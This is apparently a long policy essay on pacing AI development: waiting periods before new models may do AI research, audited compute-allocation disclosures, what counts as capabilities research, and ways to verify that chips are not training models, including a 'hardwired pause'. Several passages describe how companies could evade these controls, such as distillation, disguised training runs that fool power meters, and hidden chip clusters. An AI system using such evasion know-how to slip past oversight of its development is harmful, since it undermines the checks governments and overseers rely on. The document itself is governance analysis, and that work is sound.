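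A company could also get around the rule through distillation, by having the new model write thousands of worked solutions and training the old model on them. The old model would have completed its waiting period but would now have some of the new model's abilities. The law should therefore treat the retrained model as a new version and ban training on the output of a model still in its waiting period.

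Under a waiting period, the company could still legally speed up its research by running ten times as many copies of its old model, or by writing better software to coordinate them. A waiting period doesn't limit how much AI research a company does, so it would need to be combined with a cap on the computing used for that research.

The rule should also bind customers. Anthropic's trial binds only Anthropic, so a rival could buy access to a new Claude model the day it is released and use it for AI research while Anthropic's researchers were still waiting. Amodei's wording for the law, that the model "cannot be used" for this purpose, is broader because it doesn't specify by whom.

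### How much time a waiting period buys

A company that trained four models a year, each making research 25% faster than the last, would lose about 60 days a year to a 75-day wait and about 11 days to a 14-day wait. Lifland gives similar estimates from the AI Futures Project's much more detailed model of AI progress.

| Waiting period | Delay before AI can fully automate AI research | Delay before AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
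|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These estimates are medians from very wide ranges. For the longer period, Lifland assumes the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. If companies could exempt small improvements, the delays would be shorter. For the 14-day period, he assumes the company keeps to it throughout the acceleration. The later milestone is delayed more because the company loses time with each new model, and loses more as the models become better researchers.

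Two months is not much time if full automation is close. *AI is advancing faster than our plans to manage its consequences* (Daily Maverick, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project expects AI to outperform the best human AI researchers during 2027 unless there is a deliberate slowdown. Many people think this forecast is too early. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. Even on a slower timetable, 60 to 90 days seems better suited to inspecting each model than to solving alignment.

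Lifland welcomes the proposal as a first step and thinks even Anthropic's trial is useful practice. He is less impressed by the company's six-week delay in pretraining its next model. Research continued during that time, and he estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The Straits Times reports that the delay let Anthropic move people to security work and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems, so it may have improved safety more than it slowed capabilities.

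Lifland recommends a waiting period longer than 90 days but doesn't give a figure. A nine-month wait, for example, would affect AI research much more than a 90-day one. If a company trained a new model every three months, its researchers would be using a model three generations behind the newest. If each generation made them 25% faster, they would work at about half the speed the newest model allowed (1 ÷ 1.25³ ≈ 0.51). The real slowdown might be smaller, because slower research would also lengthen the gaps between models.

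A longer wait would also create a larger overhang. The company would hold several finished models that it couldn't use for research, and if the rule ended suddenly or the company broke it, the speed of research could almost double at once. The agency would therefore do better to change the waiting period gradually.

A country that limits automated research also gives up some of its lead over others. ChinaTalk expects the United States would lose a significant part of its lead over China under such restrictions, but probably not all of it. Lifland believes the US should pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the negotiations failed because China was determined to race, he would have the US resume development as slowly as it could without losing. A waiting period might still be useful then, because the government could adjust its length as the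 lead changed.

### Weak and strong recursion

Ball thinks much of the alarm about RSI confuses two kinds of recursion. In what he calls weak recursion, a technology is an important input to making better versions of itself. Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron, railways carried the materials for new railways, and programmers use software to write software. In strong recursion, a technology could plan and carry out the development of its successor by itself, which as far as anyone knows has never happened.

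He thinks METR's study is good evidence of weak recursion but almost no evidence of strong recursion. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and he suspects that human researchers usually specified them, guided by aims that executives had set.

Ball expects that weak recursion could bring faster progress over the next year than anyone has seen, and more danger from AI in fields such as cryptography and chemistry. He supports embedded evaluators, audits and the disclosure of worrying incidents. He also wants governments around the world to require that people keep real control over AI development. But he opposes a ban on using AI to help build better AI.

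One of his reasons is that the same abilities can do good as well as harm. A model that is better at designing chemicals may help a poisoner, but it may also find new materials. His other reason matters more for a moratorium. Every leading company relies on AI for safety work, including watching agents for misconduct, improving security and studying how models work internally. Some of that research also makes models more capable, and a ban that covered such research could make AI safety much harder, perhaps impossible.

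This is a strong argument against a total ban but a much weaker one against a waiting period. Researchers could keep using older models for everything, and the newest one for work not meant to make its successors more capable. The overlap between safety and capabilities research would still cause disputes, but a company that lost one would only have to wait a few months to use its best model for the disputed work, and could use older models in the meantime.

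Ball's distinction between weak and strong recursion is also less clear in practice. Suppose each of the thousand agents in case E proposes one experiment a night, and a researcher has to approve them all. At one minute each, this would take her nearly 17 hours. She would probably read a few carefully and approve the rest, and she would read fewer as the agents improved. People would formally control the research throughout, and nobody could say exactly when weak recursion became strong.

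In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) accepts Ball's distinction but argues that even weak recursion might justify slowing down. AI-assisted research could move faster than institutions can respond, whether or not AI controls the research. Passing a law can take longer than developing a new generation of models, and security teams may still be dealing with one powerful model when others publish an equivalent that anyone can download. Leicht also doubts that regular reports would keep regulators informed, since a lot could go wrong between two quarterly reports in 2027. Anthropic's three unreleased models support this doubt, because a company working at that pace could finish more than one model between reports.

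He thinks a pause would be a blunder, but he wants governments to be able to slow AI down when they need to. If nobody has prepared a good method, he expects politicians to choose something cruder, such as calling in the chief executives and telling them that RSI is now banned. AI companies might therefore be better off with a speed limit than without one.

Leicht also describes a speed limit as a practical way to ban strong recursion, but a waiting period would only partly do this. If each model had to wait 60 days before working on the next, there could be at most about six generations a year, or four with a 90-day wait, however quickly the models worked. That would rule out the most extreme scenarios, in which AI goes through many generations in a few weeks. But each generation could still be a large jump, and after the 60th day a company could leave the whole research programme to its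 model. The law should therefore also require people to choose the aims of the research and to understand and approve each large training run. Ball would presumably support that, since he wants people to keep this control.

### Deciding case E

The company in case E is developing a new model, even though its agents run only on an existing one. The agents design experiments for the successor, which the company would otherwise have no reason to run. Under a moratorium on frontier development, the company should have to stop. Having human researchers design the same experiments shouldn't exempt it, since the moratorium is meant to stop more capable models, whoever designs them.

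A limit on individual training runs wouldn't stop the company. If each agent's experiment used 10²¹ FLOP, the thousand experiments would together use 10²⁴ FLOP a night, or about $1.6 million of chip time at DeepSeek's speed and prices. Each would be far below the level at which MIRI's draft treaty requires approval, although the draft's separate restrictions on research might still forbid it. The rule should count the experiments together and include the agents' inference, which would add less than a ten-thousandth to the total.

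If the law slowed development without stopping it, the company could use its agents once their model's waiting period had ended. The model could still be in that period even though it is already on sale, because a company might release a model a week after training it. The company would also have to keep people in charge of the research, which might mean running fewer agents than it could afford.

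In either case, customers could keep using the model. The company could also use its thousand agents for other work, such as answering customers' questions or checking its software for security flaws. The chips would do much the same kind of calculation whatever the task, so an inspector who wanted to find out what the agents had done on a particular night would have to read their instructions and the code they ran.

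## Separating permitted from restricted work inside a company

An AI company could collect that evidence by logging every job its chips do, and an outside auditor could check the log. A government could then limit the computing used for capabilities research, meaning work that produces a more capable model, and leave the company free to do everything else. Nobody would have to decide whether the model in case E is permitted. The company's nightly experiments would count towards the limit and the hospital's letters in case A wouldn't, even if both use the same model.

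### Accounting for every chip

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes an accounting system in which a company would log each job and the chip-hours it used. For a research job, the log would also show who was responsible and which code and data they used. If an agent started the job, the log would identify the agent, and the agent's own entry would list the jobs it had launched. In one hypothetical example, an auditor could trace a run of 96,000 chip-hours to a particular employee, script and collection of web text.

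The company would then sort the jobs, partly with AI and partly by hand, and convert hours on different chips to a common unit, such as H100-hours. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities research if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. That includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating and filtering training data, training runs, and any internal inference that supports these.

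About every two weeks, the company would publish the share of its computing that went to each use, and an auditor would verify the figures. The slowdown would come from a further requirement to move computing from capabilities research to other uses. Larsen and Dean's blog version of the proposal illustrates this shift with an invented company.

| Use of computing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
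| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer conversations later used for training | 2% | About 1% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Programs that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle chips | 7% | 7% |

The total for capabilities work, which includes conversations that the company later trains on, falls from 66% to 20%. If the company had 500,000 chips, it would have 100,000 for building better models instead of 330,000. Ordinary service to customers would go from 95,000 chips to 255,000, and the hospital's chatbot might well get cheaper.

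### A year's delay

Larsen and Dean estimate that a slightly tighter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion (a period of extremely fast progress in which AI improves AI) by a year. They call the estimate rough. Lifland expects a much shorter delay, about two months, from a 60- to 90-day waiting period, but that estimate is for when AI can fully automate AI research, which is a slightly different milestone.

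A cap on the share of computing has a weakness that the single figure hides. Going from 66% to 15% cuts research computing by a factor of 4.4. If the company's total stock of chips doubles every year, its research will have as much computing as before after

ln(4.4) ÷ ln(2) ≈ 2.1 years.

The cap therefore sets research back once and then lets it grow as fast as the company can buy chips. A government that wanted a lasting slowdown would have to keep lowering the percentage, or limit the amount of computing used for research instead of the share.

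ChinaTalk points out that each step up in capability takes several times as much computing as the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its computing loses less ground than the size of that share suggests. This is reassuring for Americans worried about their lead over China, but disappointing for anyone hoping to gain a lot of time. Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up a more durable arrangement, such as the AI 2040 plan or MIRI's treaty.

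Fist and colleagues also favour moving resources away from the riskiest research, but only after automated research has crossed a threshold that makes severe risks likely. Companies would lose no resources before then. But the research might cross that threshold before the accounting works, so companies should start keeping the records now, even if no limit ever follows.

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every way of slowing AI, short of switching the chips off, depends on records of how companies allocate their compute. Suppose a company has to wait before using a new model for research. To enforce that rule, an auditor has to know that none of the company's chips is running the model for research, because the company could get around the rule with a single unexamined data centre.

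### What counts as capabilities research

*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets three conditions for a definition. First, restricting the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially. Second, the restriction should still do so when companies rename or rearrange their work to escape it. Third, reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a job, even if they disagree about how much the job contributes to AI progress.

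Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities research would satisfy all three. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition because it lets companies use their remaining computing resources for safety work, and because outside access to models spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. They therefore exempt some work, including what they call narrow safety activities and narrow product development, but would consider dropping one or both exemptions if they caused too many disputes.

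In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work than exempt work that speeds up progress. They also don't worry much about activities that need hardly any computing. Dean and Larsen take a similar view. They admit they have no precise definition, but think the exact wording matters little as long as companies can't use exempt computing to make large gains in capability.

Counting borderline work as capabilities research makes sense under a cap. If an auditor wrongly counts a safety project, the company can still run it within its 15% or 20% allowance. A full moratorium has no allowance, so the same mistake would end the project. A definition written for a slowdown would therefore need more careful exemptions before a government could use it for a full moratorium.

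Safety research is the hardest work to classify because it can also make AI more capable. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop training on human feedback, partly to get AI systems to do what people want, and it also made language models much better at following instructions. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* gives other examples of work that improves both safety and capabilities, and discusses the incentives for researchers and organisations to do more of it. If safety research were exempt, those incentives would be stronger, because a company would pick the safety projects that also improved its products.

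Dean and Larsen's definition would count all such work, so a team developing the next version of human feedback would compete for computing with the teams training the next model. That could hold back some valuable safety research. But in Dean and Larsen's example, research with little effect on capabilities would get almost three times as much computing as before, so safety researchers as a group might have more computing overall.

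The milder version of Lifland and colleagues' plan reserves 25% of computing for safety research and would require companies to publish all the code and results from that share, with limited exceptions. An auditor would only need to check that they had published everything, rather than decide what each project is for. A company that used this share to improve its models would give its discoveries to competitors, and outsiders could easily spot the worst abuses.

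Some of the best safety research may be impossible to publish. Daniel Tan suggested in May 2026 that AI companies probably have a store of alignment research that they can never release because it reveals too much about their post-training. Companies would have to fit such work into the 5% or so left over for everything else, or drop it. Publication could also backfire if a safety project turned out to improve capabilities, since companies in countries without a limit could use the result immediately.

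Product work raises a similar problem. Suppose engineers halve the computing a model needs to write an answer, in order to serve customers more cheaply. Reinforcement learning also consists largely of writing answers. If that writing takes 81% of each training step, as it did for the smaller CantoneseLLM model, each step would take about 60% as long as before, and the company could do roughly 1.7 times as much reinforcement learning within the same allowance. The engineers' project should therefore count as capabilities research. Work on the chatbot's appearance or billing system shouldn't, and it would use so little computing that misclassifying it would hardly matter.

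How an evaluation is classified should depend on who uses the result. A company may test a finished model to see whether it could help somebody make a weapon, or run the same test on two experimental models to choose the better training method. Dean and Larsen count evaluations as inference inside the company, which they divide by whether it significantly affects capabilities. A workable rule might exempt tests of a finished model that are used to decide whether to release it or how to secure it, and count tests of experimental versions as part of the experiments. Researchers would still learn something from the exempt tests, but much less than from unlimited comparisons.

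Customer conversations are hard to classify because the company may not know, when its model answers a question, whether it will later train on the answer. Dean and Larsen would count the computing behind a conversation as capabilities work if the company trains on the conversation, even in paraphrase. If the company in their example trained on a quarter of the conversations in its 51%, another 13% of its computing would count as capabilities work, raising that total from 20% to about 33%. To stay under its limit, the company would have to train on fewer conversations or give up other research. The law should count this computing in the period when the training happens. Otherwise, a company could save up a year's conversations and train on them all at once without exceeding its limit.

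### Giving all the computing to customers

Lifland and colleagues' simplest option is a pause in which all computing goes to outside customers. It would remove most of these disputes because an auditor would only have to confirm that each job served a real customer, not determine how it affected capabilities. They think the US government could today order companies to slow down with almost no preparation, and a rule this simple is a good candidate for an emergency.

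Requiring all of a company's computing to go to customers would be a poor permanent rule. A company obeying it literally could not do safety research, test its models or correct faults in them, and would need an exemption even for the programs that check customers' requests for misuse. Customers might also not want that much computing. In Dean and Larsen's example, they start with 21%, including the conversations used for training, so their use would have to grow almost fivefold to fill all the chips. The rule should let companies leave chips idle, or they would be tempted to invent customers.

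Lifland and colleagues see this option as a stopgap until governments can enforce an arrangement that allows training again. That seems right, since a few weeks without safety research would do little harm.

### How far outsiders could trust the figures

Any limit on inputs gives companies a reason to underreport their capabilities research. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because of the pressure a slowdown would put on companies. They worry most about computing missing from a company's records and capabilities work the company has miscategorized. Either can happen without anyone lying. For example, members of a team whose budget depends on how their work is categorized can convince themselves that the more convenient category is the right one.

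Lifland explains that an auditor therefore has to check both that the chips in the records did what the company claims and that the company isn't using any others. Dean and Larsen believe that additional measures could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to mislead the auditor. If that means 6% of all a company's computing, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities research might really be using 21%. That would exceed its 15% limit by 40%, but would still be less than a third of the 66% it started with. A cap could still work with errors of that size, but they would undermine a ban more, because 6% of a large company's computing is enough to make real progress.

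Publication would help the auditor. Each report would describe perhaps 30 exempt research projects, chosen at random in proportion to their computing. If a tenth of the exempt computing really went to capabilities research, the chance that at least one of the 30 projects came from that tenth would be

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%.

If only 1% did, the chance would be 26% for a single report but more than 99.9% over a year of fortnightly reports. Somebody would still have to recognise what the project was from the company's own description.

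Dean and Larsen also want false reports to have consequences. Companies could first include the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, then move them into financial reports or another channel with real liability. Executives who were liable for the figures would probably check their staff more carefully. Liability wouldn't stop executives determined to deceive, or employees who hid work from them, and Dean and Larsen list both as remaining risks.

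Even accurate figures can mislead if researchers learn to get more out of each chip-hour. Lifland and colleagues accept that computing is an imperfect proxy, so they propose that the government measure what the models can do, partly with private tests, and adjust the required shares if capabilities rise too quickly. Other limits have the same weakness. Larsen and colleagues rank a perplexity limit, which companies could also game, below other ways of pacing. Combining two limits that companies would have to evade in different ways is probably better than using either alone.

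### Restricting the research itself

Westover and Sheffield can ignore research that needs little computing because they are designing a slowdown, and researchers usually have to test a good idea on many chips before it improves a frontier model. Such research could matter more in a long halt. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, they cut it by a factor of 1.7 in six months and about 59,000 in ten years. Small experiments could contribute a lot to the ten-year reduction.

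MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades, so *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* restricts the research itself. The parties would stop research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. The second category might include ways of training a model on chips too scattered to inspect. The restrictions could later extend beyond today's machine learning methods, because a completely different approach might need so little computing power that a limit on training runs would not cover it.

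MIRI's team estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research. Governments would track their work through interviews, whistleblower programmes and ordinary intelligence work. This would be easier than policing every programmer in the world, but much harder than inspecting a data centre, because people can take ideas home.

The team concedes that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea" but argues that it is necessary because better algorithms would weaken a limit on computing alone. It cites as precedents governments' existing restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research and US restrictions on publishing some nuclear research. The comparison is limited because few people outside the weapons business need to know how to design a warhead, whereas a better way to train neural networks is useful to hospitals,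 banks and astronomers.

The boundary of the forbidden research is vague. A statistician who finds a faster way to fit large models may not know whether it would work on a chatbot without trying it on one. MIRI expects the restrictions to do negligible damage outside AI but accepts that they may have to be somewhat broad within it. Researchers could tolerate this more easily if the treaty listed specific topics and let them ask for a ruling before they started.

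A government that tracks researchers could also abuse that power. MIRI admits this and suggests safeguards such as narrow legal authority, international oversight and transparency. It mainly argues that the alternative is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling the first superintelligence. This argument is strong for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but a person who thinks it is far off, or may never come, would be accepting surveillance of scientists for very little benefit. Fist and colleagues, who are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, want governments to avoid creating any new regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

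Whether to restrict research itself, as well as the computing it uses, should depend mostly on how long the restriction is meant to last. For a slowdown of a year or two, a cap on research computing achieves most of the effect, and banning the research itself would do more harm than good. A halt lasting decades would probably fail without restrictions on research, so anyone who proposes one should defend those restrictions openly.

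### Deciding cases E and F

The log would make case E fairly easy, because it would link each of the 1,000 agents to the experiments it had launched. All of that computing would count as capabilities research. If each experiment used 10²¹ FLOP, the night's work would take around 800,000 chip-hours at DeepSeek's speed. A company with 500,000 similar chips has 12 million chip-hours a day, so the experiments would use about 7% of its computing. Under a 20% cap, the company could keep running them every night, using a third of its allowance. Under a moratorium, it would have no allowance and would have to stop them. Agents that spent the night looking for security flaws in the company's software would be exempt under both rules, provided the company didn't train on their work.

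The seller's accounts show the customer in case F as ordinary outside use, whatever its 50 agents are doing. A cap would widen this gap, because the seller would have far more computing to offer customers and would probably lower its prices. Two rival companies could even do much of their research on each other's models, and both would report serving customers. Lifland raises this possibility, and also the possibility that a customer shares its research with the company that sold it access.

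If the customer in case F is itself a company building frontier models, the access it buys and any chips it rents should count towards its own limit. Under a moratorium, the customer should not be allowed to run the agents for this purpose. Any results it passes back to the seller should count towards the seller's limit. A university group or a team studying safety should be able to use the agents without permission, and would need approval only for a training run large enough that anyone would need it. At about $50 per million tokens, roughly what Willison's estimate for GPT-6 Astra implies, 50 agents would cost $2,500 a night. A university could afford that for a while, but it would make little progress towards a frontier model without running large experiments of its own.

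The duty to declare this research has to fall mainly on the customer. Some customers have agreements under which the seller keeps no record of their conversations, so the seller may be unable to find out what their agents did. But the seller knows how much each customer buys, and it could report when another AI developer buys a large amount. An auditor could then compare those reports with the developers' declarations.

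## Checking whether chips are running or training models

An auditor who compares declarations still depends on companies to describe their own work, so governments that distrust each other would want evidence they could collect themselves. Training a model and running one differ in ways that an inspector can sometimes measure from outside, even when the chips are the same.

### How training differs from inference

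Chips training a model communicate far more than chips running one. During pretraining, thousands of chips work on different batches of text and calculate how the weights should change. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that every chip has to share its results with all the others before the next step can start. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, so at two bytes each, one full set of changes is about 1.3 terabytes.

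Serving customers mostly means receiving and sending text, which takes up very little space. An informal forum post, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, estimates from Google's traffic that a rack of servers equivalent to about 100 Nvidia H100 chips takes in only around 20 kilobytes a second.

Training also needs more memory. Chips running a model store its weights and working notes on each conversation. Chips training a model also have to store corrections to the weights and running averages of earlier corrections. In a common set-up, training takes 16 bytes per weight, so V3 would need nearly 11 terabytes to train, compared with 1.3 to run at two bytes per weight. But full memory is only weak evidence of training, because a busy service can also fill its memory with notes on conversations.

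A site's electricity use is more revealing. In a large training run, all the chips calculate at once and then wait while they exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. When the chips are running models for customers (inference), requests arrive at random, so the peaks and dips in different chips' power use mostly cancel out. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study that found about 3% of power capacity to spare during training, because the chips peak together, compared with 21% during inference.

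Frontier training runs also last a long time. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, estimates in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra for four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. A chatbot's answer takes seconds or minutes, but agents can work for days, as OpenAI's did on the Navier–Stokes problem, so a long job isn't necessarily training.

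The only difference that always holds between training a model and running it is that training changes the weights. An inspector could calculate a digital fingerprint of the weights file, a short code that changes if any weight changes, and calculate it again a week later. Comparing the two would show whether the company had altered that file, but not whether it was training a copy elsewhere.

### Reading the electricity meter

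For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded five seconds at a time while the chip trained or ran 17 open models, or did work unrelated to AI. Their program distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The easiest part to recognise was the update of the model's weights, when the chip draws less power, probably because it is waiting for its memory.

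The two researchers then disguised training in four ways and tested each disguise with a detector built from examples of the other three. The detectors caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises and 48% to 88% under the fourth, which an extra rule raised to at least 98%. The disguises made training 28% to 69% slower. This is a good result, but it comes from a single chip, and inspectors would have to attach probes to a great many.

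Chips already report their own power use, temperature and activity. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) showed that these readings can reveal training, although accuracy fell to 43% when training was disguised in the way that was hardest to detect. A bigger problem is that the operator's software passes on the readings, so a dishonest operator could falsify them.

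One meter on a building's incoming supply would be much easier to install and protect. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested this idea on simulated data centres. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1% of recordings without a large training run. A day contains 288 such recordings, so a site with no large training runs would set off about three false alarms a day.

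Combining a whole day's readings works better. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the method caught at least 87% of training runs that used the best disguise the researchers found. In small tests, that disguise also made training take roughly twice as much computing, or more. But Kimpson and colleagues haven't tried the method on a real data centre, and their meter detects a regular rhythm that other work can also produce. An alarm would be a good reason to send an inspector, but not enough evidence to punish anyone.

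### Why reinforcement learning is harder to recognise

These methods work best on pretraining, when thousands of chips do the same thing at the same time. In reinforcement learning, the model spends most of its time generating attempts at tasks. This is inference, so the chips communicate little and draw power irregularly, as they do when running a chatbot. A company may also update the weights on separate chips, and a meter on the other chips would then record little except inference.

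According to the forum post, existing prototypes for checking inference would probably do little to slow reinforcement learning. The writer later became more optimistic and expected stronger versions of some of the prototypes within months.

Reinforcement learning still leaves evidence because it keeps changing the model. A company usually serves customers with the same version of a model for weeks, but during reinforcement learning it updates the model every few minutes. The model's attempts at training tasks also go to a scoring program rather than a customer. To detect reinforcement learning, inspectors therefore need to know which version of the model wrote a piece of text and where the text went. They also need to look at all of a company's sites together, since different parts of one job can run in different buildings.

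### The methods in Article VII

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets out its checks on chip use in Article VII. Every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, would have to be at a declared, continuously monitored site. The coalition's technical staff would choose the methods from a list and update them.

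| Method | What it does | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Show which machines and cables are present and whether anyone changes them | Ready |
| Meters outside the chips | Look for the rhythm of training | Tested on one chip and in simulations |
| Re-running declared work | Shows whether the declared model wrote the text | Prototypes |
| Slower links between machines | Make large training runs impractical | About a year for external devices; no chip has a built-in limit |
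| Controls inside the chips | Report or restrict what a chip does | Two to five years for secure versions |
| Switching chips off | Stops everything | Ready |

Among verification methods, inspectors and cameras have the longest track record. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities, and every commercial nuclear plant in the United States has two resident inspectors. But a data centre looks the same whether its chips are training a model or running one for customers, so inspectors there would mainly protect the meters and make sure nobody moved a cable.

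Inspectors can learn more by re-running requests. The operator declares which model it is using, and inspectors record the requests and answers that pass through the cables. They then give a random sample of those requests to the declared model on a machine they trust and compare its answers with the recorded ones. If the operator has trained the model since declaring it, many of the answers will differ.

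Re-running sometimes produces a different answer even when the operator is honest, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order of their calculations. Current prototypes allow about 1% of the text to differ. The forum post estimates that re-running alone would have to be about a hundred times as accurate to stop reinforcement learning.

Even a perfect match shows only that the declared work took place, and the chips may also have done something else. Inspectors would therefore also calculate how much computing the declared work needed. If a site has 10,000 chips and its customers' requests would keep 6,000 of them busy, the operator would have to explain what the other 4,000 were doing. The post describes this check as probably practical, though at the time nobody had demonstrated a robust version.

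Re-running work also puts privacy and security at risk. A random sample could include the hospital's patient letters from case A, and the trusted machine needs a copy of the company's weights. In the version of the treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, the international agency would re-run the work at its own facility, though the site also says inspectors should see only what they need. A sealed machine inside the data centre would be safer if it reported only whether the answers matched and both governments trusted it.

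### Slower links

Limiting the speed of the links between chips would make large training runs impractical, so inspectors wouldn't need to recognise them. The forum post gives 400 gigabytes a second as a typical speed between racks. At that speed, V3's 1.3 terabytes of corrections would take about three seconds to transfer. At one gigabyte a second, a limit the US government once asked for comments on, they would take 22 minutes. The run behind R1's experimental predecessor had 10,400 steps, so with one transfer per step, the transfers alone would take more than five months. A limit of 100 kilobytes a second would still leave enough room for customers' text, but a single transfer would take about five months.

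In practice the delay would be shorter, because engineers are learning to train with less communication. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups have already pretrained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds. These models are much smaller than V3, but the trend is bad for this method. The paper also reports finding no analysis of which limit would stop frontier training without disrupting legitimate large-scale computing. A limit would slow pretraining more than reinforcement learning, because much of the work in reinforcement learning needs little communication.

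A limit couldn't apply to every link, because V3 doesn't fit on one chip and several chips have to exchange data quickly to write a single answer. In the newest systems, according to AI Central's *Tools For The Job*, manufacturers combine one type of chip for reading the customer's request with another for writing the answer, so the links between the two types would also have to be exempt.

Controls inside the chips could be more precise, but they will take longer. MIRI's team expects secure versions to take two to five years to develop, followed by more time to make new chips or modify old ones. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes simpler checks that governments could introduce in about a year to establish where exported chips are, who uses them and what for.

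### Switching chips off

If none of these methods gives inspectors enough assurance, Article VII requires the owner to switch the chips off, and someone has to keep checking that they stay off. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for international agreements and regard a complete shutdown as a reliable last resort.

Under the power-off rule, better verification lets people use more AI. If the available methods are poor, the ban on training can still hold, but only because many chips are off. The hospital in case A could then lose its chatbot even though nobody had found anything wrong with it. A government that promises people that they can keep using existing AI should therefore pay for verification research before a moratorium starts.

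### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed a way to rely less on such checks. Under their "hardwired pause", the world would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. Three members of the group, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, outline the plan in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* and in an English version in Mint.

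The pause would begin when factories stopped producing training-capable chips. Governments could enforce that halt because few companies can make the necessary equipment. Only the Dutch company ASML supplies the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it depends on one German company, Zeiss, for mirrors. Governments would register the existing chips and check that nobody was using them for training. Once factories were making enough inference-only chips, governments would retire the old chips.

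Eichengreen and colleagues think a pause could then last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. They assume that the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can confirm that the other is pausing too. They also want a thorough count of existing chips, strict monitoring of chip factories, and regulation to stop the developers of approved models from exploiting their monopoly. Scientists might still use training-capable chips for declared research in internationally governed "scientific preserves".

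Wesley Holliday told Nautilus that an inference-only chip would restrict certain operations needed for training, and that it could also block any model that hadn't passed safety standards. Blocking unapproved models is probably more important. Calculating corrections during training takes much the same multiplications as making predictions, so it may be hard to design a chip that runs models very well but is useless for training them. A chip that ran any model could also be used to generate attempts for reinforcement learning. If the chip ran only approved models, a company couldn't keep loading the new versions that training produces.

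The most extreme design builds the model into the chip. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes the HC1, made by the Toronto start-up Taalas, which permanently stores a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. Taalas says the chip generates about 17,000 tokens a second for one user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200. At the same density, V3 would need about 84 such chips. Companies have had little reason to buy hardware that becomes obsolete with the next model, but during a pause no new model would replace it for years.

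A hardwired pause also addresses a weakness of ordinary pauses. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that if countries keep adding computing power during a pause, a secret project needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier. Suppose a country hides 1% of its chips and would need two years to finish a forbidden training run on them. If its total stock doubles every year and it still hides 1%, after three years the hidden chips could finish the same run in three months. Adding inference-only chips wouldn't shorten the time in this way.

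### Old chips, hidden chips and cheaper training

The chips that already exist are the most immediate difficulty. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Fithian puts the minimum for training GPT-6 Astra at 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the total, so a count that missed a few percent of the chips could miss enough to train a frontier model.

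Fithian replies that chips are expensive business equipment, so they leave records when companies make them, sell them and claim tax deductions for them. He also thinks a project on Astra's scale would be very hard to disguise. That seems right for 100,000 chips in one place. MIRI's team thinks clusters of 10,000 would probably be easy to find too, but it is unsure about 1,000 and expects clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that checks on declared chips can't cover a secret data centre. Barnett thinks new chips are much easier to track than those already sold, which is a reason to start tracking early.

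Small clusters become more dangerous as training requires less computing. If OpenAI used 100,000 chips for five months, training Astra took about 365 million chip-hours. The table shows how much computing the same result would require after a ten-year pause.

| Yearly fall in the computing needed | Chip-hours after ten years | Roughly equal to |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 6.3 million | 8,700 chips for a month |
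| Threefold | 6,200 | Eight or nine chips for a month |
| Sixfold | 6 | One chip for six hours |

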